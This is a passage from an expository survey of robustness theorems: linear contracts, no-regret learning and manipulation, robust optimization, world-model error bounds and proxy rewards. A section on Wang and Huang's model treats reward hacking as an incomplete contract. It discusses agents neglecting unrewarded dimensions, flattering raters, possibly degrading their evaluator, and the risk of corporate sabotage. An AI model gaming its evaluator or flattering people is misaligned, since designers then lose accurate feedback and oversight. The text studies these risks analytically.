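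Bonuses are more fragile than shares of output. Suppose the known action always produces 900 and costs the worker 100. A bonus of 110 for reaching 900 leaves the worker 10 and the employer 790. But if the worker discovers a gamble that costs them nothing and reaches 900 one time in ten, otherwise producing nothing, it earns them 11 on average. They take it, and the employer's expected profit drops to 79. With a one-third share, the worker would keep to the known action, which would earn them 200, against 30 for the gamble.

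Carroll proves that no single contract has a better worst-case guarantee than the best linear one. The proof starts with any contract, plotted as pay against output, and finds the worst average outcome that a worker might still choose. It then draws a straight line that passes through this point and never falls below the contract. A contract following this line pays the worker at least as much at every output, so the worker's fallback is at least as good. The employer's profit rises with the worker's pay along the line, so the employer's guarantee is also at least as good. Removing any fixed payment then leaves a linear contract.

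If the best known action costs c and produces y on average, the optimal share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)². In the example, the share is one third and the guarantee is 400. A later paper, *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, shows that choosing at random among linear contracts improves the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor.

The result assumes that the worst possible output is zero. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda points out that this assumption excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which developers can't rule out for an AI agent. It lists the trade-off between preventing such harm and keeping the agent useful as an open problem.

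In Carroll's formulas, the guarantee falls quickly if the worker can do damage or benefit privately from an action. If the worker could cause a loss of up to L, the optimal contract pays a share of y + L, so that the worker has something to lose by doing damage. The guarantee in the example becomes 1,000 − 20√(900 + L). It falls from 400 to 200 when L is 700, and to zero when L is 1,600. If an unforeseen action could be worth 300 to the worker apart from pay, the guarantee falls to 100, and at 800 it falls to zero. Carroll therefore says that the model does not suit cases where the worker might steal all the output.

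### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

Carroll's employer can at least measure output. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI agent whose evaluator measures only part of what the designer wants. They treat the reward as an incomplete contract and claim to derive reward hacking from five assumptions:

- Quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
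- The evaluator's output has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- Each pair of tools that work together can add a new dimension of quality.

They also assume that the agent weights the reward by λ and the designer's true objective by 1 − λ, where 0 < λ < 1. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the unrewarded dimensions, so the true value falls short of the best achievable.

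The listed assumptions do not imply this result. A single score equal to the designer's true objective has fewer dimensions than quality, but an agent that maximizes it does exactly what the designer wants. The proof works because the formula for the agent's behaviour gives some dimensions no reward.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator rewards only one, at its true weight. The loss is 0.1% of the best achievable value if λ is 0.1, 5% if λ is 0.5, and never more than 29%. Quality cannot go below zero in the model, so the agent can neglect an unrewarded dimension but cannot damage it. Carroll's model also excludes such sabotage.

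Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, because the number of dimensions grows faster than evaluators can cover them. Their assumptions do imply that the covered fraction shrinks towards zero, but they have not proved that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. Extending the square-root example to many dimensions gives a counterexample. With λ at 0.5, the loss falls from 5% when the evaluator covers half the dimensions to 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth, because rewarding only a few dimensions diverts little effort from the rest.

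The model is more useful for predicting the direction of hacking. Dividing the agent's weight on each dimension by the designer's weight shows which dimensions will get too much effort, at least when all dimensions are equally easy to improve. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, the model predicts flattery. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test such predictions but report none. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluator. Their theorems do not cover this case because the theorems assume a fixed evaluation.

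## Online learning theorems on what a regret bound protects

An online learner can only use past results to predict future ones, and an opponent can exploit this by making the best option in one round the worst in the next. The central theorem of online learning limits the learner's regret for every possible sequence of results.

### The Hedge algorithm

In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of N options and then sees the loss of every option, which is between 0 and 1. The *Hedge* algorithm, also called multiplicative weights, works like this:

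1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
4. Return to step 2.

Seldin (2025) proves the regret bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* by tracking the total weight. Let H be the learner's total expected loss and B the total loss of the best single option.

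- The total weight starts at N. A round with expected loss h multiplies it by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), so it ends at no more than N·e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
- The total weight is at least the weight of the best option, which ends at e^(−ηB).

Combining the two and taking logarithms gives H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The 8 comes from a sharper version of the first step, which Chernov proves in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games"* (2010). The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √((T/2)·ln N). With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 a round. A million options would raise the bound only to about 263.

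The bound holds even if an opponent with unlimited computing power knows the algorithm and sets the losses, as long as it sets each round's losses before the learner's random draw. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the randomness is essential. Each round, an opponent can predict a deterministic learner's choice and give that option a loss of 1 and every other option a loss of 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would lose 10,000, while at least one of the 100 options would lose no more than 100.

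No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. If every loss is a coin flip between 0 and 1, any learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, but the luckiest of 100 options loses only about 4,875.

The best η depends on T, which the learner may not know. Chernov's version lets η fall over time, which raises the bound to about 215. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) describes a newer algorithm that removes nearly all of this increase when there are very many options. The bound rises much more if the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked. It can then run Hedge on estimated losses, a method called EXP3, but Seldin's bound for this is about 3,035.

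### Opponents that react

Hedge's guarantee compares the learner with the best single option, given the losses that actually occurred. A different learner might have faced different losses.

Suppose two firms, a learner and its rival, each set a high or low price every round. The learner's loss is 0.25 if both prices are high, 0.75 if both are low, 0 if only the learner's is low, and 1 if only the rival's is low. The rival always copies the learner's previous price.

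A low price reduces the learner's loss in that round by 0.25, whatever the rival does. Hedge therefore soon sets a low price almost every time, and so does the rival. Over 10,000 rounds the learner's total loss is nearly 7,500, yet its regret is below 60. If it had always set a high price, its total loss would have been 2,500, because the rival would have kept its price high too.

Arora and colleagues define *policy regret* to capture this difference. It is the learner's loss minus what it would have lost if it had played the best fixed option from the start and the opponent had reacted to that option. In the example, policy regret is nearly 5,000. They also point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by repeating an action that provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad.

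No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Suppose that picking option A in the first round makes every later loss 1, whatever the learner does, while picking B makes every later loss 0. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that starts with A half the time has an average total loss of about 5,000, while always picking B would have given a loss of 0. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because the two options have the same loss in each round. A learner that always starts with B fails against an opponent that swaps the roles of A and B.

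A learner can do better if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds. Arora and colleagues' learner keeps each choice for a block of rounds, then updates once using its average loss over the block. In the pricing example, the average loss is at most 0.29 a round over a block of 20 high prices and at least 0.71 over a block of 20 low prices, so the learner discovers that high prices are better. Updating once per block slows learning, and policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. The method relies on the opponent forgetting earlier rounds, so it doesn't protect against irreversible damage.

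### How a seller exploits a learning buyer

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can profit from a buyer whose regret is low. Its main result is about *mean-based* learners, which almost never pick an option whose total past payoff is well below the best option's. Hedge and EXP3 are mean-based.

A seller offers a buyer one item per round for 12,000 rounds. The buyer must decide whether to buy before learning the price, as an advertiser may bid without knowing the auction's minimum price. The item's value to the buyer varies by round, and the buyer learns separately for each value. The seller gives the item away for the first 6,000 rounds and then charges $1.

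| Value of item | Share of rounds | Gain per purchase, first half | Gain per purchase, second half | Buyer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 25% | $1.00 | $0 | Never |
| $0.50 | 25% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | At the very end |
| $0.25 | 50% | $0.25 | −$0.75 | After round 8,000 |

When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer still pays $1 because the early free items keep the total payoff from buying above zero. The seller earns $2,000 in rounds 6,001 to 8,000, when the buyer always buys, and another $2,000 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time. The best fixed price would have earned $3,000. The buyer has no regret in the technical sense, because neither always buying nor never buying would have been better at any of the three values.

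The seller can add more bidding options and time the price changes carefully to take nearly all of the $6,000 the items are worth to the buyer. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth is only partly protected. In the same example, the seller can still earn $3,500 by accepting only 50-cent bids for the first third of the rounds, then accepting 25-cent bids as well, and charging the buyer what it bids. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end because the 25-cent bid failed in the early rounds and its total payoff never overtakes that of the 50-cent bid.

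Braverman and colleagues' remedy is a learning rule that also lets the buyer, at each value, act as it would at any lower value. When the item is worth 50 cents to the buyer, it can copy its behaviour at 25 cents and stop buying much earlier. Having no regret about these extra options corresponds to truthfulness in an auction, where no type of buyer gains by posing as another. The buyer's average purchases and payments therefore approximately satisfy the constraints of a truthful auction, so over many rounds the seller can earn no more on average than it would by charging the best fixed price.

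### The Stackelberg cap

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends this analysis to general two-player games. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most an opponent can earn per round by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy and having the learner best-respond to it. An opponent can earn at least about this much against any no-regret learner by playing the fixed strategy until the learner adapts. In some games, it can earn much more against a mean-based learner.

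Here is a version of their example. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent profits only if the learner plays Right against Bottom, but the learner prefers Middle if Bottom is more likely than Top.

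Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The learner settles on Left in the first half. Early in the second half, Left's total payoff drops below zero, but Middle's is still close to −5,000, so the learner switches to Right and stays there until almost the end. The opponent earns about 9,000. The learner's total payoff is about zero, and no single option would have earned more.

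*Swap regret* reveals the mistake because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each option, in every round it was played, with the single option that would have done best in those rounds. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner about 4,500 more. Theorists call ordinary regret *external regret* to distinguish it from swap regret.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's choice. In each group, low swap regret means the choice was nearly a best response to the opponent's average play. The opponent could have announced that average as a fixed strategy, so it earns little more than the Stackelberg value in any group. A learner can get low swap regret by running a separate copy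 of a no-regret algorithm for each option and combining their recommendations.

Low external regret is enough in two cases. If the learner has only two options, it implies low swap regret. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, any extra gain for the opponent is an equal loss for the learner, and the regret bound limits that loss.

The cap can take a long time to become useful. Hartline shows that the opponent's excess is at most C times the learner's swap regret per round, where C depends on the game and can be enormous. In one of his examples, the opponent earns 1 a round when the learner makes a choice that lowers the learner's own payoff by ε, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is zero, but if ε is 0.01, a learner with a swap regret of 0.01 a round may make that choice every time. As with almost truthful mechanisms, a tiny loss for one side can mean a large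 gain for the other. The cap also limits only the opponent's gain, and the Stackelberg outcome may be bad for the learner.

### Learners that cannot be manipulated

Mansour and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If an algorithm does not guarantee low swap regret, an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value in some game by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

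Games with private information or several moves per round need a stronger condition. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines *profile swap regret* and proves that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of such games. Efficient algorithms can keep it within a multiple of √T. However, calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard, so an outside auditor may be unable to confirm from the record alone that a learner kept it low.

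Several learners facing one opponent are harder to protect than a single learner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. Even if every seller's algorithm has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. The sellers could act as a single learner by sharing secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust one another enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

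Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, provided every seller uses them. If one seller deviates, an extended version still guarantees low swap regret for each remaining seller. But the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium every round, which is a set of strategies where no seller gains by deviating alone. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithms can both protect the group and guarantee low external regret in general games, unless computing Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

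### When the learner's own solver is approximate

Hedge keeps a weight for every option, which is impractical when the options are all the routes through a city. Another standard algorithm, *follow the perturbed leader*, adds a random bonus to each option's past total and picks the option with the highest result. It needs only a solver that finds the best option for given totals, but for many problems the fast solvers are approximate.

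A small additive error does little harm. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) shows that the learner still has approximately zero regret when the solver's answer is always within ε of the best. The error adds at most about ε to the loss each round.

A solver that guarantees only a fraction of the best total is more dangerous. Suppose it always returns an option with at least half the highest total. Option A has a total reward of 1,000 so far, and option B has 500. From now on, B receives 1 per round and A receives nothing.

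- The solver may keep returning A until B's total reaches 2,000.
- If A and B then swap roles, the solver may return B until A's total reaches 4,000.
- After another swap, it may return A until B's total reaches 8,000.

The learner earns nothing in these 10,500 rounds, although every answer meets the solver's guarantee. Random bonuses of around 100 would protect a learner with an exact solver, but they make little difference to totals in the thousands. An opponent who can predict the solver's errors can continue the pattern indefinitely.

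Low regret may be impossible for any fast algorithm in such problems. Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) point out in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* that a fast learner with low regret could be turned into a fast, nearly exact solver by giving it the same problem every round, which would force its average choice towards the optimum. Such a learner therefore cannot exist if no fast algorithm can solve the problem nearly exactly.

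Kakade, Kalai and Ligett therefore introduced a weaker standard, *α-regret*, which compares the learner with a fraction α of the best fixed option's payoff:

α-regret = α × (best fixed option's total payoff) − (learner's total payoff).

In the example, the learner fails to meet even this standard with α = ½. Dudík and colleagues show that follow the perturbed leader does achieve low α-regret with some kinds of approximate solver, including the maximal-in-range solvers that keep VCG auctions truthful.

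*Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber, 2017) gives a more general method for linear payoffs, which works with any solver that guarantees a fraction α of the best payoff. Over T rounds, the method's α-regret per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), and it calls the solver about log T times a round on average. This prevents the total failure in the example, but a learner with α = ½ may still earn only half of what the best fixed option would have earned, however long it learns.

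### Forecasts for unknown decision-makers

A forecaster may not know who will use its predictions or what losses those users' choices will bring. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that doing well on one measure of accuracy does not protect every user.

The *Brier score*, for example, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose four kinds of day are equally common:

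| Weather | Forecast chance of rain | Squared error | Farmer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100% | 0 | $65 |
| Dry | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| Rain | 30% | 0.49 | $100 |
| Dry | 70% | 0.49 | $65 |

The Brier score is 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The farmer can cover the crops for $65 or risk losing $100 if it rains, so they cover the crops whenever the forecast is above 65%. This costs $57.50 a day on average, compared with $50 for never covering them.

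One solution is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that it rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibrated forecasts protect every user, but the worst-case error of calibrated forecasting shrinks more slowly than the regret on a single accuracy measure. Kleinberg and colleagues instead measure *U-calibration error*, the forecaster's largest regret under any bounded scoring rule. They prove that every decision-maker who acts on the forecasts has low regret if and only if this error is small relative to the number of forecasts, T. Their algorithm keeps the error within a constant multiple of √T, which matches the rate for a single scoring rule.

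The theorem covers yes-or-no events and users with bounded payoffs who choose the best action for each forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know any user's payoffs. The theorem still compares each user only with the best fixed action, so it guarantees only that the farmer will do nearly as well as the better of two policies, always covering the crops or never covering them.

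## Robust optimization theorems and planning with a wrong model

An online learner can correct its choices as results come in, but a factory setting its production plan for the year or a robot starting a long task often has to commit before anyone knows how wrong its model is. Robust optimization handles such decisions by defining in advance a set of conditions that might hold, then choosing the plan with the best worst-case result across that set.

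### The max-min problem

The list of possible truths is the *uncertainty set*, U. Write V(x, u) for the value of decision x if the truth is u. The robust, or max-min, problem is to

choose x to maximize [the smallest V(x, u) over all u in U].

The quantity in brackets is a proxy for the true value of x. If the truth lies in U, this proxy never exceeds the true value, so a stronger optimizer can only find a decision with a higher guaranteed value.

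In the earlier example of 1,000 options, 999 are worth 0.5 and the last has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0. If U allows only the last option to take any value from 0 to 1, its worst case is 0, and the robust optimizer picks one of the others. But to choose this U, the designer has to know which option is doubtful. If U allows every option any value from 0 to 1, every worst case is 0 and the optimizer has no basis for choosing.

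The floor guarantees that the robust optimizer does no worse than it predicted, but the optimizer can still regret passing up a better option. If the doubtful option were really worth 1, the optimizer would still reject it and get 0.5 less than that option would have given.

Carroll's employer also solved a max-min problem, with an uncertainty set that contained every collection of actions the worker might have. Uncertainty sets can contain reward functions too, such as all those that correlate well enough with a proxy.

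### Protecting one constraint

Suppose a factory makes 100 products, all equally profitable per unit, and has 1,000 machine hours. It estimates that each unit of each product takes one hour, but the true figure for any product could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. If aⱼ is the true time for product j and xⱼ is the number of units, the plan must satisfy

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ ≤ 1,000.

The plan has to fit for infinitely many combinations of production times, but the factory only needs to check the worst one, in which every product takes 1.1 hours. It can therefore safely make 909 units, compared with the 1,000 it would plan if it trusted its estimates.

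In general, if āⱼ is the estimate of a coefficient, dⱼ is its largest possible error and b is the limit, the robust constraint is

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a safety margin that depends on the decision. Other uncertainty sets give other margins. For example, an ellipsoidal set, which limits the sum of the squared relative errors, gives a margin proportional to √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²). *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that a set with flat faces turns a linear problem into a somewhat larger linear problem, while an ellipsoid adds a quadratic constraint. Computers can solve both kinds of problem efficiently, so robustness need not make the original problem much harder.

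### The price of robustness

All 100 products are unlikely to take their longest possible time at once. Bertsimas and Sim therefore proposed a *budget of uncertainty*, Γ, which limits how many coefficients may differ from their estimates. The worst case then uses the budget where it hurts most:

Σ āⱼxⱼ + (sum of the Γ largest dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

In the factory, the best plan makes equal amounts of every product, because concentrating on a few would increase the margin. The total number of units, N, must then satisfy N(1 + 0.001Γ) ≤ 1,000.

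The plan is also fairly safe when more than Γ coefficients are wrong, provided the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Bertsimas and Sim showed that the probability of breaking a constraint with n uncertain coefficients is then at most e^(−Γ²/2n). In the factory's even plan, each error is 0.1 times a random number between −1 and 1, and the plan runs over 1,000 hours only if these 100 numbers add up to more than Γ. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded errors.

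| Budget Γ | Units made | Output lost | Limit on the chance of running over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | None |
| 10 | 990 | 1.0% | 61% |
| 30 | 971 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 952 | 4.8% | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 909 | 9.1% | 0% |

A budget of 30 gives up less than a third as much output as full protection does, with about a one in 90 risk of running over the available time. That low risk depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one worn part changes the time for all 100 products by the same percentage, equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and +10%, the same plan runs over in 35% of cases.

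An optimizer can also invalidate the probability bound by favoring underestimated options. Suppose the factory has 10,000 candidate products that each take exactly one hour, but its estimates are evenly spread between 0.9 and 1.1 hours. A planner picks the 100 products with the lowest estimates, which average about 0.901 hours. With a budget of 30, it plans 1,074 units, which take 1,074 hours, so the plan is certain to exceed the limit. With full protection, it plans 999 units and stays within the limit. The worst-case guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed among the chosen products.

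### When the truth lies outside the set

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, state the standard assumption that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within this set". If each product really takes 1.2 hours, the factory's fully protected plan needs 1,091 hours, and the guarantee no longer applies.

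Enlarging the set worsens the best result that can be guaranteed, and a set that includes everything physically possible may leave no acceptable decision at all. In an example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, building a communication network to carry a rare surge with the same short delays as everyday traffic would be too expensive, but losing the surge traffic altogether would also be bad.

They propose treating the set as a normal range and requiring performance to decline gradually outside it. The designer chooses a number α, and a constraint may be violated by at most α times the distance between the true data and the set. In the factory, if every product takes t hours longer than the set allows, the fully protected plan runs over by 909t hours. To limit the overrun to 800t hours for every t, the designer has to cut production to 800 units.

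This extends the guarantee to larger errors in the quantities the designer modelled. It does not protect against effects missing from the model, such as a fire that destroys the machines.

### Small errors over a long plan

A robot planning a sequence of actions needs a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Researchers often call a learned one a *world model*. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the planner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is less than 1. The *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible total discounted reward. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, and 0.99 gives 100.

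Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced, bounds what this error can do to the predicted value of a policy. If the model has the rewards right, the predicted and true values of any policy differ by at most

δh(h − 1).

The bound grows with roughly the square of the horizon h because the model can make an error at each of about h steps, and each error can affect up to about h of later reward. At each step, the probability that the model's prediction differs from what actually happens is at most δ.

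Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this reasoning counts some errors more than once, because a path that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again from scratch. They instead track how much probability the true and predicted futures still share. After t steps, this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The resulting bound is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

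No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a robot really earns 1 a step forever, but its model includes a chance of δ at each step of falling into a state with no further reward. The error in the predicted value is then exactly B. With δ = 0.001, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as a share of the largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
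| 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 | 91% |

A planner that picks the best policy according to the model loses at most 2B. This is the 2ε bound with policies as the options, so it holds for a planner of any strength. The factor of 2 is almost necessary. Suppose that in the model two actions each have probability δ of ending all reward, while in reality one is safe and the other has probability 2δ. The actions tie in the model, so the planner may always choose the dangerous one. With a horizon of 10 and δ = 0.001, it then loses 0.177, and the bound is 0.178.

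### Where the model has no data

The error δ is a maximum over every state and action, including those the training data never covered. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) traces false predictions in learned world models to gaps in data coverage. A model may therefore be almost perfect where it had training data and badly wrong elsewhere. If the model's error is 1 for even one action, then δ is 1 and the bound allows an error of h − 1, nearly the whole possible reward. A planner may head for the very states where the model overestimates the reward.

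One remedy is to collect data where the model is weak. The same paper uses predictors of hallucination to reward exploration there, and adapts a pretrained model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 real runs.

Another remedy is to plan pessimistically, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do so. MOReL adds permanent halt states to the model wherever its predictions are highly uncertain, so plans that pass through those places stop earning reward. Robust planning gives each state-action pair its own uncertainty set of transition probabilities and finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over those sets.

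In a simple case, robust planning is the same as planning less far ahead. Suppose every action in the model leads to one next state with certainty, and the worst state is one with no further reward. If the true probabilities may differ from the model's by up to δ, the worst case sends the robot to that state with probability δ at every step. The robust planner then acts like an ordinary planner with discount factor γ(1 − δ) instead of γ. With δ = 0.001, a horizon of 1,000 steps shrinks to 500.

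### Reversed rankings

The simulation lemma limits how much a planner can lose. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair if the proxy ever ranks two policies in the wrong order. Whether it does depends on which policies the optimizer may use. In the cleaning example, a proxy that ignores the kitchen was safe as long as the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. But if the robot may randomize, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time has a proxy value of 0.4 and a true value of 1.4.

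Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the optimizer is limited to policies close to optimal, or to nearly deterministic policies. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask the same question about transition models. They call two models *exploitable* if some policy is better than another in one model and worse in the other. Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because a policy visits states with different frequencies in different transition models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem that covers both rewards and transition models. It has three conditions:

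- Each value function gives different values to at least some policies.
- The two value functions don't rank all policies identically.
- The set of allowed policies contains an *open subset*. This means that it includes some policy along with every policy that results from changing its action probabilities slightly.

Under these conditions, some pair of allowed policies is always ranked in opposite orders.

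The proof treats policies as points in a space, where a small change in the action probabilities is a step in some direction. Each value function has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Suppose that at some point one value function rises fastest to the north and the other to the east. A step to the north-west raises the first and lowers the second, so the policies on either side of that point form a reversed pair. Such a step exists whenever the gradients point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

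The only remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way everywhere in the open subset. But each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement in one small region implies agreement everywhere. Any path that keeps the first value constant then keeps the second constant too, and any change that raises one raises the other. The two value functions would therefore rank all policies identically, which the second condition rules out.

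### A reversal that costs nothing

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal does any harm. Suppose a robot has two parcels, each worth 1 if it arrives, and sends the first with probability p and the second with probability q. Every parcel sent arrives, but the robot's model gives the second a 1% chance of being lost. A policy's true value is p + q, and its value in the model is p + 0.99q.

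| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the first parcel, always send the second | 1 | 0.99 |
| Send the first parcel 99.5% of the time, never send the second | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The model reverses the ranking of this pair. It also reverses the ranking of some pair of policies in every open region, however small, because the two gradients point in slightly different directions everywhere. Yet sending both parcels is the best policy both in reality and in the model, so a planner that fully optimizes in the wrong model loses nothing.

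Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence of hackability, although an optimizer would rarely find such a policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

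### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't apply when the optimizer chooses from a finite list of policies, which contains no open subset. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. For any true reward, there is a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair. If the true reward is changed gradually, two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The reward at the first tie is such a proxy, because it no longer distinguishes those two policies but has not reversed any pair.

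Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a gap in this theorem. If the list contains only two policies, a proxy that ties them is constant, so any other proxy ranks them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The same happens with a longer list if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one straight line, because a tie between any two then ties them all. Ruling out these cases repairs the theorem, and they consider the correction minor.

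They also show that the repaired theorem has no equivalent for transition models. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms at random and earns 1 whenever its action matches the room it is in. Its three available policies are to match in both rooms, only in the first, or in neither. Wherever its actions take it, the first policy earns the most, the second earns less, and the third earns nothing. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies identically, but the theorem would require a model that ranks them differently without a reversal.

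In this case the model's errors are harmless because they can't change the ranking. But for finite lists in general, nobody has a simple test for whether a given pair of transition models is safe.

### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues then relax the definition to ignore small reversals. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if some policy π is better than another policy π′ by more than ε in one model and worse by more than ε in the other. The two models in the parcel example are not ε-exploitable for ε = 0.005, because no pair of policies switches order with a gap above 0.005 in both models.

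The simulation lemma shows when such disagreements are impossible. If a pair of policies violated the condition, the two gaps would add up to more than 2ε. But the models differ by at most B on each policy, so the gaps can add up to at most 2B. There is therefore no such pair if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a model error of δ = 0.001 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the square root is √(0.81 + 400) ≈ 20.02. The safe horizon is (1.1 + 20.02)/2 ≈ 10.6, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.905. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10, which is slightly more cautious.

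Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model about 100 times as accurate. But a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the possible reward grows too. If the designer instead tolerates disagreements of up to 10% of the largest possible reward, the same model is safe up to a horizon of about 112.

The formula gives the best possible guarantee from δ alone. Suppose one action keeps a robot in a rewarding state, another removes it from that state permanently with probability δ, and the wrong model swaps the two. Both gaps are then exactly B, so the pair becomes ε-exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

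Most models will do better than this worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition models with a horizon of 10 for exploitable examples. One pair with δ = 0.81 had a largest two-way gap of 0.66, and another with δ = 0.64 had a gap of 4.35. The guaranteed upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. The pair with the larger model error had the smaller gap, so δ is a poor predictor of how exploitable a particular model is.

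Within the safe horizon, a planner also loses at most 2ε, which is 0.2 out of a possible 10.6 in the worked example. This bound follows from B ≤ ε. The absence of large reversals would not guarantee it, because a model that gives every policy the same value never reverses a pair, yet a planner that relies on it may pick the worst policy. In the parcel example, reversals are widespread but the planner loses nothing.

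Shortening the horizon to make a model safe can lead the planner to reject worthwhile actions if later rewards matter. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and 5 after 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward has a present value of 3.70, so the planner takes the action. With a discount factor of 0.9, its present value is only 0.21, so the planner rejects the action even if the model predicts its effects perfectly.

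## Theorems that bound the loss from a learned reward

AI developers usually can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would judge an output. They ask people or another AI system to rate or compare outputs from an existing model, called the *reference policy*. They then fit the reward model to these judgements and use its scores as the proxy, either to train a new policy or to choose among several outputs.

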